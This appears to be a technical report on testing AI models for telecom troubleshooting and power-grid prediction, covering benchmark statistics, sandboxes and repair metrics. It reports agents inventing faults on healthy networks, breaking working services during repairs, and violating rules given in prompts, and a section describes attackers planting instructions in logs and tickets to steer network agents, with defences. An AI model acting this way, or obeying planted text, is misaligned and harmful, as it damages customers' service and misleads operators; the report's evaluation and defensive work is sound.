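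In the same table, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 57% and DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 53%. The standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so these scores don't establish which model is better. GPT-5.2 scores 75%, a lead over Claude Opus 4.5 large enough to suggest a real difference.

Guessing inflates low scores. On TeleLogs, a model that knew 17% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 27%.

Scores on these tests also depend on the number of attempts. Sana and colleagues gave each model four attempts at every TeleLogs question. The general model QwQ-32B averaged 33.6% for a single attempt but scored 39.0% when they counted its most common answer to each question. A majority vote is legitimate because, unlike AdaptKey's retries, it doesn't depend on knowing the right answer. But it takes four times as much computation, and a fair comparison has to use it for every model or for none.

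Scores on the same benchmark may also be based on different questions. The GSMA has variously described TeleLogs as having 800 or 586 test questions, and its January results used 100. *ORANBench* originally had 1,500 questions at three levels of difficulty, and the GSMA's version has 200.

Small samples are a bigger problem for NVIDIA's NOC model, which got 19 of 21 incidents right (90.5%), against 17 (81.0%) for the untrained model. The simple formula above is unreliable with so few incidents. The Wilson interval, a better method here, gives 95% ranges of about 71% to 97% for the trained model and 60% to 92% for the untrained one.

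The two ranges overlap almost completely. That doesn't prove the models are equal, especially as they answered the same questions, so the incidents on which they disagreed also matter. At best, the trained model corrected two of the untrained model's errors and introduced none. If the models were equally good, two disagreements would both favour the trained one a quarter of the time, so the test doesn't show that training helped. NVIDIA expects a clearer gap with larger and more varied data. An operator would need roughly 200 incidents for each model to reliably detect a real difference of this size.

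### Training and testing on the same rules

The simplest kind of contamination is a test question that appears in the training data. Developers can search for copies and remove them. On the *TeleLogs* page, Huawei asks users not to share or re-upload the dataset, but this is hard to enforce because Sana and colleagues released it under the MIT licence, which allows redistribution.

Removing copies of test questions from the training data doesn't help if the same program generated both sets. About 7,000 of TelecomGPT-R1-9B's training examples use the same question as TeleLogs, with the same kinds of synthetic data. *TelecomGPT-R1* cites a different work as the source of its generator, so the two programs may not be identical, but they probably apply very similar rules.

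The model's 75% on TeleLogs therefore shows that it can apply those rules to new numbers. This isn't trivial, since GPT-5.5 failed to check the antenna's tilt in a published case. The score doesn't show that the model can diagnose a fault the rules don't cover, such as a failed router card.

The 94.2% score that Zhou and colleagues reported has the same weakness, because they took their four diagnostic checks from TeleLogs' own definitions. They also generated the training explanations automatically from the correct label and the check results. Their baseline, a small conventional neural network, scored 13.2%, about the same as guessing. A script that ran the four checks would be a more demanding baseline.

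An operator can test for this by changing the rules in the question. In the TeleLogs question, a phone needs 160 resource blocks on average. Changing that to 180 and recalculating the correct answers would distinguish models that use the figure in the question from models that learned 160 in training. A harder test would use new kinds of faults. The AI Telco Troubleshooting Challenge, which accepted entries from November 2025 to February 2026, aimed to encourage models that can diagnose unseen faults, according to IEEE ComSoc.

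Real data gives a better idea of how hard diagnosis is. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) includes 51 telecom cases. An existing diagnostic agent solved 15, and the paper's own system solved 18. Adding handwritten rules raised that to 29, or 57%. The paper also tested the rules on separate cases, to check that they didn't just describe the cases their writers had seen. The telecom cases differ from those in TeleLogs, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but 57% is a more realistic expectation for a new kind of fault than 96%.

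Testing a model on a random held-out part of the developer's own data causes a milder version of the problem. AT&T tested its first OTel models this way, and NVIDIA tested its NOC model the same way. Such a test shows whether a model has learned more than the exact examples it saw. However, one question about a clause of a standard can be in the training data while another about the same clause is in the test data, and the model then only has to recognise the clause.

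The held-back questions also have the same quirks as the rest. If one model wrote all the questions in the same style, the trained model's score is higher partly because it has learned that style. AT&T could have reduced the first problem by holding back whole documents, but solving the second requires questions from people who had no part in building the training data.

### The test report an operator should demand

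A supplier that has tested its model properly can fill in the entries below in a page or two. The example is for an invented model that diagnoses router and link faults.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the model, compression, prompt and tools | Revision 3f9c, 8-bit, prompt and tool list attached |
| Source and dates of the questions, and the steps that kept them out of training | 300 closed incidents from August to October; training data ends in June |
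| Scoring rule, and how often engineers agree with it | The technician's finding decides; engineers agreed with the judge on 47 of 50 |
| Attempts per question | One |
| Number right, with a 95% interval | 240 of 300, or 80% (75% to 84%) |
| The same questions given to other systems | Starting model 222; current general model with the engineers' procedure 237; simple script 165 |
| Disagreements with the starting model | 33 incidents that only the new model got right, 15 that only the old one did |
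| Results by type of fault | Failed cards 40 of 60; other faults 200 of 240 |
| Incidents the model passed to an engineer | 12, of which 9 were too unclear to diagnose |
| Harmful proposals | None |
| All questions, answers and marks | Attached, with customer details removed |

The new model in this example is better than its starting model, since chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 33 to 15 only about 1% of the time. It beats the general model by only three incidents, which is too few to justify buying it for its accuracy. For an operator that mainly cares about failed router cards, the relevant score is 40 out of 60, or 67%, with an interval from 54% to 77%.

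Although the tests produced no harmful proposals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, because an event that doesn't occur in n trials can have a true rate of up to about 3/n. At 2,000 incidents a day, a 1% rate would mean 20 harmful proposals a day.

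## Testing the model as an agent in a simulated network

A harmful proposal does damage only when someone acts on it, and an agent acts on its own proposals. Each action also changes the network the agent has to reason about next. If card 3 of a router has failed and the agent resets card 4 by mistake, the sites behind card 4 go offline too, new alarms arrive, and the agent has two faults to sort out. A benchmark of written answers would count the mistake as one wrong answer and would not test how the agent handles the consequences.

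Small error rates also add up over the steps of a repair. If an agent gets the diagnosis right 90% of the time, the plan right 90% of the time and the execution right 95% of the time, and these are independent, it repairs 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 77% of faults. A repair of 20 commands that each work 99% of the time succeeds only 82% of the time. If the agent notices half of its failures and gets a second attempt with the same odds, the 77% rises to about 86%, but only if the failed attempt left the network as it was.

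*NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) lists mistakes that models made in simulated networks. One model gave devices the wrong addresses and broke connections that had been working. Another deleted a running program and interrupted the service it provided.

### GSMA's two sandboxes

GSMA offers two sandboxes for testing agents, inspect-kathara and 5gs-sandbox. In inspect-kathara, the agent has to diagnose and fix connectivity problems in a small network. The sandbox builds on Kathará, an emulator that runs each router and computer in its own isolated container on one machine. The routers run real routing software, so if an agent shuts the wrong port, the routes through it disappear. A tester could imitate the failed router card by shutting several ports of one router at once.

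The 5gs-sandbox is a complete 5G network in 15 containers. Open5GS, an open-source 5G core, registers phones and sets up their connections, and UERANSIM imitates the phones and base stations. An agent can configure, diagnose and optimise the network, and the sandbox measures the resulting performance. A tester could load a model's configuration for the factory slice and see whether a simulated robot gets the right connection. But UERANSIM doesn't simulate radio waves, so the sandbox can't reproduce a fault caused by an antenna that points too steeply downwards, as in TeleLogs.

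GSMA's description doesn't list the faults, the commands an agent may use or the scoring rule. An operator needs all three to compare scores, because the agent's tools can matter as much as the model. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) cites the OperAID benchmark, also built on Open5GS, in which an agent's success at repairs rose from 11% to 61% when it got tools for inspecting the network.

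### Finding faults that exist, and faults that don't

The largest public tests of troubleshooting agents also use Kathará. In *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting*, Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) created NIKA, a benchmark with 54 kinds of fault, including broken links, routing errors and attacks. They gave three models more than 30 diagnostic tools and ran each model twice on 150 incidents.

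| Model | Noticed a fault | Located it | Named the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.0% | 68.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 74.0% | 36.0% | 22.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 19.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

GPT-5 failed on roughly a fifth of the remaining incidents at each step. It located 97% of link failures but only 58% of faults caused by overloaded resources, for which it tended to give vague explanations such as "transient congestion". As the networks grew from about 11 devices to about 101, the models detected faults just as often but got worse at locating them. All three models are now old, so current ones would probably do better.

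Every incident contained a real fault, so a program that always answered "fault" would have scored 100% in the first column. NIKA therefore can't measure false alarms, which matter a lot once an agent is allowed to make repairs.

*FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) fills this gap with trouble tickets for 200 scenarios on eight emulated networks. The ticket accurately described a real fault in 80 scenarios, named the wrong device or cause in 48, and reported a fault in a healthy network in 72. Three agents, two using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and one using GPT-5, each worked through every scenario three times, for 1,800 runs in total.

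When there was a fault, the agents averaged 0.93 out of 1 with accurate tickets and 0.96 with tickets that wrongly named a healthy device as the cause, because the real fault left evidence that contradicted the ticket. On healthy networks, they reported a fault in 11%, 16% and 24% of the runs they finished. In the logs of these runs, the agents had usually disproved the complaint but then kept looking until they found something unusual but harmless to blame.

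SADE raised the most false alarms. It was the only agent with troubleshooting playbooks, which apparently gave it more possible faults to look for. An operator that adds a diagnostic procedure to the prompt should check that the procedure includes "no fault" as a possible result.

When Tseng and colleagues made the tickets vague, by removing every address and device name and making the writer sound unsure, the agents reported faults on healthy networks in 47% of finished runs, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary tickets. Claude Code's rate rose to 74%, and it ran out of turns in about half of its runs. Many customers write vague tickets. If 300 of 1,000 tickets describe a problem that doesn't exist, even the 17% rate would mean 51 invented faults.

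Neither study shows what happens when an agent acts on its diagnosis. NIKA stops at identifying the cause. In FaulT-Bench, a language model scored the proposed fixes 0.95 out of 1 on the accurate tickets, but nobody applied them to the networks.

### Repairs that break something else

Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, did check the effects. They gave agents 231 broken sets of router configurations based on maps of real networks, the largest with 754 routers. Each scenario has a list of things the network should do, such as let router A reach a certain address. After the repair, software called Batfish works out from the configuration files how traffic would flow, and this gives two scores:

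Fix score = fixed / (fixed + still broken + newly broken)

Regression rate = newly broken / (fixed + still broken + newly broken)

If a fault breaks 20 connections and the agent restores 15 of them but breaks 5 others, its fix score is 15/25, or 60%, and its regression rate is 5/25, or 20%.

In one version of the test, the agents could run Batfish themselves before submitting a repair:

| Model | Could run Batfish? | Fix score | Regression rate |
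|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | No | 45.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 18.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 20.0% | 2.9% |

Checking first cut the damage by about half for Qwen and by more than two-thirds for GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini also repaired less, which Asadli and colleagues attribute to caution, though it may also have used some of its 30 steps on checks. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) had found that models often broke working connections when they had to write the whole repair at once. Letting them open files as needed and edit in stages reduced the regression rate from as high as 34.2% to under 6%.

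An operator should expect less benefit from such a check. In the experiment, Batfish tested the repair against the same list that determined the final score. An operator's list will be incomplete, and the check will give no warning if the agent breaks something that isn't on it.

The design of the agent's tools matters too. Bracciale and colleagues asked an agent to add two sites to a customer's 25-site network, move two and remove one. It failed all six times with a raw command line but succeeded all six times with a tool that accepted a request for the whole change, tested the result and undid the change if the test failed. Six attempts is a small sample, but a split that uneven would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. The success is partly due to the engineers who built the tool, and they would have to build another for any task it doesn't cover.

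No agent damaged another customer's service in any of the pilot's 88 runs, even with access to the raw command line. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the test network keeps customers in separate routing tables, so a mistake with one customer's routes can't spread to another's. Even a reckless agent could get a perfect safety score on such a network. A better test network would include things that customers share, such as a common list of firewall rules or a router card that carries several customers' traffic.

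### Rules in the prompt

An easy way to limit an agent is to list the permitted actions in its prompt. Pandey and Küpper (2026) tested this in *Measuring Bounded Autonomy for an LLM Decomposition Planner*, using a 5G core with simulated phones. The agent decides which of the core's procedures should run as separate small programs when traffic rises, and each kind of traffic allows only certain combinations. Two models were given these rules in the prompt and still broke them in 13 of 44 ordinary cases. They broke none in 24 deliberately strange cases, where they seem to have acted more cautiously, so a test set of only extreme cases would have missed the problem.

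When software enforced the rules, all 33 usable plans on the running testbed stayed within them. However, the first version of the software's output format checked each field separately, so it would not have caught any of the 13 violations, which were forbidden combinations of permitted values. A permitted plan can also still be poor. In ten new situations, the models made the choice Pandey and Küpper considered right only five or six times. Their system never changed the core itself, so the results concern planning and not repair.

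Operators can run the tests with the software limits on to see how the whole system behaves, and again with the limits off to see how often the model relies on them.

### A test set of 600 runs

The test set below is for an agent that handles router faults. The run counts are suggestions, with the most runs given to healthy networks because existing tests neglect them.

| Class | Runs | Example | Right response |
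|---|---|---|---|
| Known fault | 100 | Card 3 hangs and 12 sites go offline | Reset card 3 and confirm that all 12 sites are back |
| Unseen fault | 100 | A type of routing error absent from the training data | Diagnose it from the evidence, or hand it over |
| Healthy network | 150 | A customer reports an outage, but every site is reachable | Report no fault and change nothing |
| Missing or contradictory telemetry | 75 | Card 3 raises no alarm, and two counters disagree | Look for other evidence, or hand it over |
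| Failed tool | 50 | The reset command times out, although the card did restart | Check the card before trying again |
| Change to roll back | 75 | A new configuration restores 12 sites and cuts off 3 others | Restore the old configuration and check all 15 |
| Malicious text | 50 | A log entry contains text meant to steer the agent | Do the same as without the text |

Some faults should need a technician, so that the right response is to hand the case over. Someone who had no part in training the model should choose the unseen faults and keep them secret. The tickets for healthy networks should range from precise to vague, since wording made a big difference in FaulT-Bench. Some should describe faults that cleared by themselves before the agent looked.

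In the rollback class, some runs should start after the damage has been done. In *BackBench*, a set of 50 scenarios in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), the agent takes over a computer already in a harmful state, such as one with lost files or a malicious program running, and has to make it safe again. For a network, the tester could load a colleague's faulty configuration change just before the agent starts. This also tests whether the agent can undo a change it didn't make and has no record of.

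Scoring should depend on the network's final state and on what happened during the run, rather than on a stored list of steps. *NetArena* accepts any sequence of actions that repairs the network, which avoids TeleCom-Bench's problem with exact matching. It also generates new scenarios at random, which makes the answers hard to memorise. Zhou, Ruan and colleagues also trained a very small model in their simulated network, and it learned to write valid commands. An operator that trains a model in a simulated network needs a different network for the final test.

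Six hundred runs are affordable. Running all three agents through FaulT-Bench once also required 600 runs, which took about 59 hours on one workstation and cost $165 in model fees.

### Measuring repair and harm separately

Six numbers cover most of what an operator needs to know:

| Measure | What to count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Repair rate | Fault fixed, and everything else still works | Runs with a fault the agent could fix |
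| Harmful action rate | The agent broke something that was working | All runs |
| Needless action rate | The agent changed anything at all | Runs on a healthy network |
| Missed escalations | The agent did not hand the case over | Runs that needed an engineer |
| Unnecessary escalations | The agent handed the case over | Runs with a fault the agent could fix |
| Recovery time | Minutes from the fault to restored service | Runs with a fault the agent could fix |

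Software outside the agent should count service interruptions by testing every service after every action, because the agent's own check may cover only the twelve sites it was trying to restore. Testing only at the end of the run would miss a healthy site that the agent cut off for ten minutes and then reconnected. Some repairs unavoidably interrupt service, so the tester has to decide in advance how much interruption each scenario allows.

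Bracciale and colleagues classify each run as a clean success, dangerous success, clean failure or destructive failure. A run that restores twelve sites but disconnects a thirteenth is a dangerous success, though many benchmarks would count it as just a success.

The harmful action rate can matter more than the repair rate. If a network has 2,000 incidents a day that an agent could fix, an agent that repairs 90% of them and does harm in 3% leaves 200 for the engineers and causes up to 60 new faults. One that repairs 80% and does harm in 0.3% leaves 400 and causes about 6. Most operators should prefer the second agent, because an unrepaired incident takes an engineer's time, whereas a new fault may take healthy sites offline.

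Average recovery time is misleading if it covers only successful repairs. An agent that fixes the easy half of the faults in 5 minutes each and never fixes the rest would average 5 minutes and look better than one that fixes every fault in 10. Counting each failure as the full time limit, say 60 minutes, raises the first agent's average to 32.5 minutes, while the second's stays at 10.

Six hundred runs can't show that serious harm is very rare. Even if none of them produced a harmful action, the true rate could still be about 0.5%, or 10 harmful actions a day in a network with 2,000 daily incidents. Bracciale and colleagues suggest that networks need a rate of around one in 100,000. Demonstrating that would take about 300,000 harmless runs, and at six minutes per run, one machine would need more than three years. Many machines could share the work, but the scenarios would have to differ,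 since repeating one scenario a thousand times reveals little about the others. The operator therefore has to rely partly on limits that make the worst actions impossible.

### Malicious text in logs and tickets

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, and it can mistake one for the other. Some of the text a network agent reads comes from outsiders, such as tickets written by customers and log entries that repeat what a connected device sent. An attacker could try to steer the agent by putting instructions in that text, which, unlike tampering with the model's weights, requires no access to the model.

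In 2025, Dario Pasquini and colleagues at RSAC Labs and George Mason University showed that an outsider could plant misleading text in the telemetry read by AI agents that run IT systems, and get the agents to compromise those systems. They also built a defence that cleans the telemetry before the agents read it. It blocked these attacks without making the agents worse at their normal work.

This defence should suit network alarms, because most of their fields have a fixed format, such as a time, a code or a number, and software can remove or replace anything else. It is much less suitable for tickets and engineers' notes, because their useful content is free text. For those, an operator can separate reading from acting. A model without tools that change the network summarises the ticket, and ordinary software passes on only a few checked fields, such as the site and the type of problem.

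A list of permitted actions gives only partial protection. Resetting a router card is permitted, for example, but an agent misled by false input may reset a healthy one. Pandey and Küpper explicitly say their limits are not meant to handle false input.

The operator can test whether text planted by an attacker changes the agent's actions by running the same incidents in the sandbox with and without it. Each version needs several runs because agents vary from run to run. FaulT-Bench is only a partial substitute because its misleading tickets contain honest mistakes. The agents rejected most of those tickets by checking them against the network, but an attacker would try to avoid claims that are so easy to check.

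### What the simulator leaves out

NVIDIA publishes a reference design for saving energy in radio networks that uses a simulator from the test company VIAVI. The simulator generates artificial data on how busy each cell is and what speeds users get. An agent reads the data and proposes a policy, such as switching off some cells at night. The simulator then runs the policy to test whether service suffers, so a bad policy doesn't affect real customers.

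The test's weakness is that the same simulator supplies the data and scores the result. If the simulator assumes that phones near a switched-off cell can always connect to a neighbouring one, the agent will propose switching off cells that seem unnecessary, and the simulator will show that nobody lost service, though in a real town people in basements might. Measurements from real cells, or even a second simulator built by someone else, would be a better test.

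Emulators such as Kathará run real software, but Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues acknowledge that NIKA can't faithfully reproduce faults that occur only at high speeds or in special hardware. For example, a tester can shut a router card's ports but can't easily imitate a card that corrupts one packet in a thousand when it gets hot. The routers in FaulT-Bench also run open-source software, even though some of the networks were designed for Cisco equipment. *NetConfArena* (2026) comes closer to an operator's equipment because agents had to use vendors' own command lines across 3,840 runs.

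Scale is probably the biggest gap. Pandey and Küpper's testbed registers up to five phones at a time, so it couldn't reproduce the rush to re-register that prolonged AT&T's outage. In a five-phone network, removing the faulty change would have restored service within seconds, and an agent that did so would have received full marks.

A failure in the sandbox is more informative than a success, because an agent that breaks a network of 20 devices isn't ready for a larger one, while one that keeps it running may still fail on the real network.

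### Replaying past incidents

Recorded incidents contain messy data that simulators tend to leave out. The tester feeds the agent the alarms in their original order, including duplicates, gaps and wrong timestamps, along with the ticket as written. A random sample of past incidents also has a realistic share of false alarms. Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues cite BiAn, an Alibaba Cloud system that identified the faulty device in 95.5% of 357 real incidents. GPT-5 scored only 68.7% on NIKA, but BiAn was designed for Alibaba's network, so its higher score doesn't mean that real incidents are easier.

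However, a recording can't respond to the agent's actions. If the engineer reset card 3 and the agent proposes rerouting traffic first, the recording doesn't show what would have happened. Replay can therefore test the diagnosis and the first proposed action, but usually not the rest of the repair.

An operator can learn more by combining the two methods. It rebuilds a past incident in the sandbox and gives the agent the recorded alarms up to the agent's first action. After that, the sandbox simulates how the network responds to each action.

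Past incidents can also test the sandbox itself. The tester applies the engineer's original fix in the sandbox and compares the result with the record. If the twelve sites came back in reality but stay offline in the sandbox, the sandbox is wrong, and its scores for similar repairs can't be trusted. An operator should try this with a few dozen incidents before relying on the scores to put an agent into shadow mode.

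## Training and testing models that predict the state of a power grid

A telecom agent's test scores are only as reliable as the simulated network it was tested on. Grid models allow a more reliable test, because testers can check a predicted state against the power-flow equations. In November 2026, two groups of researchers ran this check on the main open grid models and found failures that the developers' headline figures don't show.

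### The power-balance equation

At every bus i, active (ordinary) power has to satisfy

pᵢᵍ − pᵢᵈ = Σₖ vᵢvₖ (Gᵢₖ cos θᵢₖ + Bᵢₖ sin θᵢₖ)

and reactive power has to satisfy

qᵢᵍ − qᵢᵈ = Σₖ vᵢvₖ (Gᵢₖ sin θᵢₖ − Bᵢₖ cos θᵢₖ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| pᵢᵍ, pᵢᵈ | Active power that generators at bus i produce, and that consumers there use |
| qᵢᵍ, qᵢᵈ | The same for reactive power |
| vᵢ, vₖ | Size of the voltage at buses i and k, where 1 is the normal value |
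| θᵢₖ | Voltage angle at bus i minus the angle at bus k |
| Gᵢₖ, Bᵢₖ | Strength of the connection between i and k, which depends on the line's resistance and reactance; zero if no line joins them |
| Σₖ | Sum over all buses k, including i itself |

The left side is the power the bus has left over to send out, and the right side is the power the voltages drive into the lines. Any difference between the two is the imbalance at that bus.

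Small errors in the angles cause large imbalances. For example, a line with no resistance, B = 20 and both voltages at 1 carries 20 × sin θ, in units of 100 megawatts (MW). At an angle difference of 4.3 degrees, that is 150 MW. If a model predicts 3.3 degrees, the equation gives only 115 MW. Reactive power is just as sensitive to the size of the voltages. On the same line, a 1% error in one voltage changes the reactive flow by about 20 Mvar, the reactive equivalent of megawatts.

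The DC approximation makes the equation linear by setting every voltage to 1, ignoring resistance and replacing sin θ with θ.

### From a grid to a graph

Graph neural networks suit this problem because their calculations follow the layout of the grid. Each node (a bus, or roughly a substation) holds numbers such as its demand and voltage limits, and each edge (a line) holds its resistance, reactance and capacity. In each round, every node combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours and the lines that connect it to them. All the nodes use the same trained weights, so one model can run on a grid of any size.

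Each round carries information across only one line, so after eight rounds a bus has received nothing from more than eight lines away. But losing a large generator changes flows across the whole grid, so GridSFM, the model from Microsoft Research and its partners, also gives every node a summary of all the nodes of its type in each of its eight layers. Unlike the usual graph, GridSFM's graph represents lines and transformers as nodes too. It also has nodes for closed loops of lines, because the voltage differences around a loop must add up to zero.

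GENCO, the main model of the GridFM project, represents buses and generators as nodes and lines as edges. After each round, it calculates the voltages and the power imbalance at every bus, then passes the imbalance into the next round. Conventional solvers use imbalances in a similar way, but GENCO learns how to correct them from examples.

### Simulated training data

Utilities rarely publish detailed records of their grids, so developers train these models mostly on simulated cases. The GridFM project's generator, gridfm-datakit, makes a power-flow case in four steps, according to Puech and colleagues:

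1. It scales the demand at every bus by a factor taken from a real daily pattern, then by a random factor for each bus. With factors of 0.9 and 1.1, a bus that normally uses 50 MW would use 49.5 MW.
2. It varies the lines' resistance and reactance and shuffles the generators' costs.
3. It solves AC-OPF to find the cheapest generator settings.
4. It removes some lines, transformers or generators, leaves the settings of the remaining generators alone, and calculates the new state.

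The last two steps are in that order because a line can trip before operators have time to adjust the generators. The resulting cases include realistic overloads. In one dataset, 79% of cases had at least one overloaded line, but only 1.2% of all lines were overloaded. For AC-OPF training, the data generator removes components first and then solves for the cheapest settings, so every case stays within the limits.

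Puech and colleagues compared simulated cases with 15,000 real snapshots of Hydro-Québec's grid. The simulated values were about as varied as the real ones, except for reactive demand, which varied less. However, two datasets can be equally varied and still contain different situations. Large grids also take a lot of computation to simulate. Each AC-OPF case for a 10,000-bus grid took more than a minute on one processor core.

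GridSFM's training cases come from 54 grids, most with 500 to 4,000 buses. Microsoft Research shuffled the costs of 40% of the generators in each case so the model couldn't memorise which plants are cheap.

### Masked values and a penalty for broken physics

During training, the model receives part of each solved case and predicts the rest. At a bus with only consumers, the power is known, and the model predicts the voltage magnitude and angle. At a bus with a generator, the active power and voltage magnitude are known, and the model predicts the reactive power and voltage angle. GENCO's input has a zero wherever a value is unknown. The project's training software can also hide values at random, much as developers train some language models to fill in missing words.

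GENCO's loss has one term for wrong values and another for broken physics:

L = D(x, x*) + Σᵢ λᴺ⁻ⁱ Rᵢ

D measures the difference between the final prediction x and the solver's answer x*. Rᵢ is the average imbalance across all buses after round i, and N is the number of rounds. The factor λ is less than 1, so later rounds count more. With three rounds and λ = 0.5, the weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

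The second term reduces imbalances but doesn't force them to zero, because training trades them off against the other errors. Averaging also makes a large local error look small. An imbalance of 80 MW at one bus adds only 0.04 MW to the average for a 2,000-bus grid.

GENCO calculates each generator's reactive power directly from the reactive power balance equation, so reactive power always balances at the generator's bus, but the result may be more than the generator can produce.

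The version of GridSFM that Microsoft Research released in May predicts voltages, angles and generator outputs separately, then calculates the line flows from the voltages. This makes the flows match the voltages, but nothing ensures that the generators' output matches the flows. Microsoft is therefore only half right when it writes that this method keeps the model "on the AC manifold by construction", meaning among the states that obey the AC equations.

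The September version predicts only the generators' active power and the voltages at their buses. Conventional software then solves the power-flow equations for everything else. When Microsoft Research adapts this version to a particular grid, the loss adds up the errors in the predicted settings, the generation cost, any violations of limits and any failure to solve the power-flow equations.

The September paper also describes a problem that more training can't fix. The valid states of a grid can form separate regions with impossible states between them. As demand rises, the cheapest valid state may jump from one region to another. A neural network's output changes continuously, so it has to pass through impossible states to get from one region to the other. Microsoft Research therefore trains the adapted model on a relaxed problem, which allows violations but penalizes them, and then repairs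 the model's answer.

### What the developers report

| Model | Developers | Training | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENCO | IBM, Hydro-Québec, ETH Zurich and others | Separate models for each task and grid in the speed tests | Up to 29 times faster than an exact power-flow solver, and up to 81 times faster for AC-OPF |
| GridSFM-Open, May | Microsoft Research | 54 grids in the open version | Median cost error of 2.23%; under 5% in 83% of cases |
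| GridSFM, September | Microsoft Research and university partners | 54 grids | Cost error of 2.45% before adaptation |
| LUMINA | Argonne and partners | 10 grids of 14 to about 13,700 buses | Fast AC-OPF predictions that transfer between grids |

GENCO's speed tests are unusually fair because they compare a GPU with a full 84-core processor rather than a single core. The model isn't worth using on a 500-bus grid, where it was only about twice as fast as the exact power-flow solver. On grids of 2,000 and 10,000 buses, it was 28 to 29 times faster than the solver, with average imbalances similar to the DC approximation's. It took about twice as long as the DC approximation but also predicted voltages and reactive power.

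The results on Hydro-Québec's real data were less encouraging. GENCO was trained on 200,000 simulated cases of that grid and then adapted with 15,000 real snapshots, or about ten months of half-hourly records. Its average imbalance was 3.36 MW, worse than the DC approximation's 2.90 MW. A model trained only on the real snapshots did much worse, at 21.1 MW, so the simulated cases clearly helped.

GENCO needs fine-tuning for any new grid. After training on 100 other grids, it had an average power imbalance of 11.1 MW on a new 118-bus grid, compared with 2.3 MW for the DC approximation. Fine-tuning on 1,000 solved cases reduced GENCO's imbalance to 1.9 MW.

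GridSFM's 2.45% error was measured under new operating conditions on the same 54 grids used in training, although Microsoft Research calls it "zero-shot". Microsoft reports that the May version's cost error on an unfamiliar 6,470-bus grid was about 14%, falling to 1.12% after fine-tuning on 1,000 cases.

The first of two 2026 papers titled *LUMINA* compares several neural network designs and training methods to see which transfer best between grids. The second adds a benchmark that reports imbalances and overloaded lines alongside prediction error. The results for GridSFM show that reporting all three is the right approach.

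### GridSFM on the Texas and South Carolina grids

In *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour tested GridSFM-Open 1.1.0 on two synthetic grids, a 2,000-bus grid laid out across Texas and a 500-bus grid laid out across South Carolina. Each grid had 500 test cases, with changes in demand, renewable output and line limits, and outages of lines and generators. They tested the original model and versions fine-tuned on 10, 100 and 1,000 solved cases. They treated solutions from Ipopt, an established open-source solver, as the correct answers.

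| Grid | Fine-tuning cases | Median cost error | Median worst imbalance, active | Median worst imbalance, reactive | Cases with an overloaded line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0 | 5.36% | 648 MW | 1,641 Mvar | 100% |
| Texas | 10 | 0.87% | 164 MW | 534 Mvar | 99.8% |
| Texas | 100 | 0.44% | 89 MW | 197 Mvar | 24.1% |
| Texas | 1,000 | 1.36% | 56 MW | 182 Mvar | 17.9% |
| South Carolina | 0 | 46.0% | 325 MW | 872 Mvar | 100% |
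| South Carolina | 10 | 4.51% | 166 MW | 433 Mvar | 100% |
| South Carolina | 100 | 8.56% | 59 MW | 60 Mvar | 100% |
| South Carolina | 1,000 | 1.08% | 56 MW | 28 Mvar | 100% |

The version tuned on 100 Texas cases had a median cost error of 0.44%, against 2.24% for the DC approximation. But it overloaded at least one line in nearly a quarter of cases, and the worst imbalance in a typical case was 89 MW, roughly the average demand of 70,000 American homes. Ipopt's imbalances were below 0.001 MW.

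More fine-tuning steadily reduced the imbalances, but the cost error went up and down, partly because of how the researchers chose which version to keep. They kept the one with the lowest cost error on a small validation set, and for the largest Texas run, 39 of the 40 validation cases involved the same kind of change. This rule also ignores imbalances and overloads, so a better one might have led them to a more realistic version.

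The overload rate for South Carolina was 100%, but one of the conventional solvers in the study also exceeded a line limit in 98.8% of those cases, so this grid probably operates very close to its limits. The number of overloaded lines is more informative than the rate. The original GridSFM overloaded a median of 149 lines per case, and the version tuned on 1,000 cases overloaded a median of 32.

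### How a prediction can be cheap and impossible

The cost of running the grid in a predicted state depends only on how much each generator produces, but whether that state is possible also depends on the voltages and angles.

Suppose a generator at one end of the line described earlier produces power for $20 per megawatt-hour. A generator at the other end produces it for $40, and customers there need 300 MW. The line can carry at most 150 MW. The cheapest solution is to run each generator at 150 MW, which costs $9,000 an hour.

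A model could predict both generators' outputs perfectly but get the angle wrong by one degree. The cost error would be zero, but by the equation the line would carry only 115 MW, leaving a surplus of 35 MW at one end and a shortage of 35 MW at the other. If the model instead predicted 160 MW from the cheap generator and 140 MW from the expensive one, the cost would be $8,800. That is only 2.2% below the correct cost, but the line would be 10 MW over its limit.

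A real grid can't have such an imbalance. If operators sent the predicted settings to the generators, the voltages and flows would settle at values that satisfy the equations but differ from the prediction. A line predicted to be safe could then be overloaded. The imbalance is therefore best treated as a measure of how much to distrust the predicted flows.

The September version of GridSFM avoids this imbalance by having conventional software calculate the flows from the predicted settings. When that calculation succeeds, power balances, but the generators may have to exceed their limits to achieve this. On a 2,000-bus Texas grid, after fine-tuning on 100 cases, the cost was within 0.1% of the optimum, but the reactive power needed at generator buses was outside the permitted range by an average of 15% of that range.

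### Using a prediction to start an exact solver

A solver such as Ipopt can need fewer steps when it starts from a good prediction. It still checks every constraint. In the Texas and South Carolina study, whenever both runs finished, the solver reached the same cost from GridSFM's prediction as from its usual starting point.

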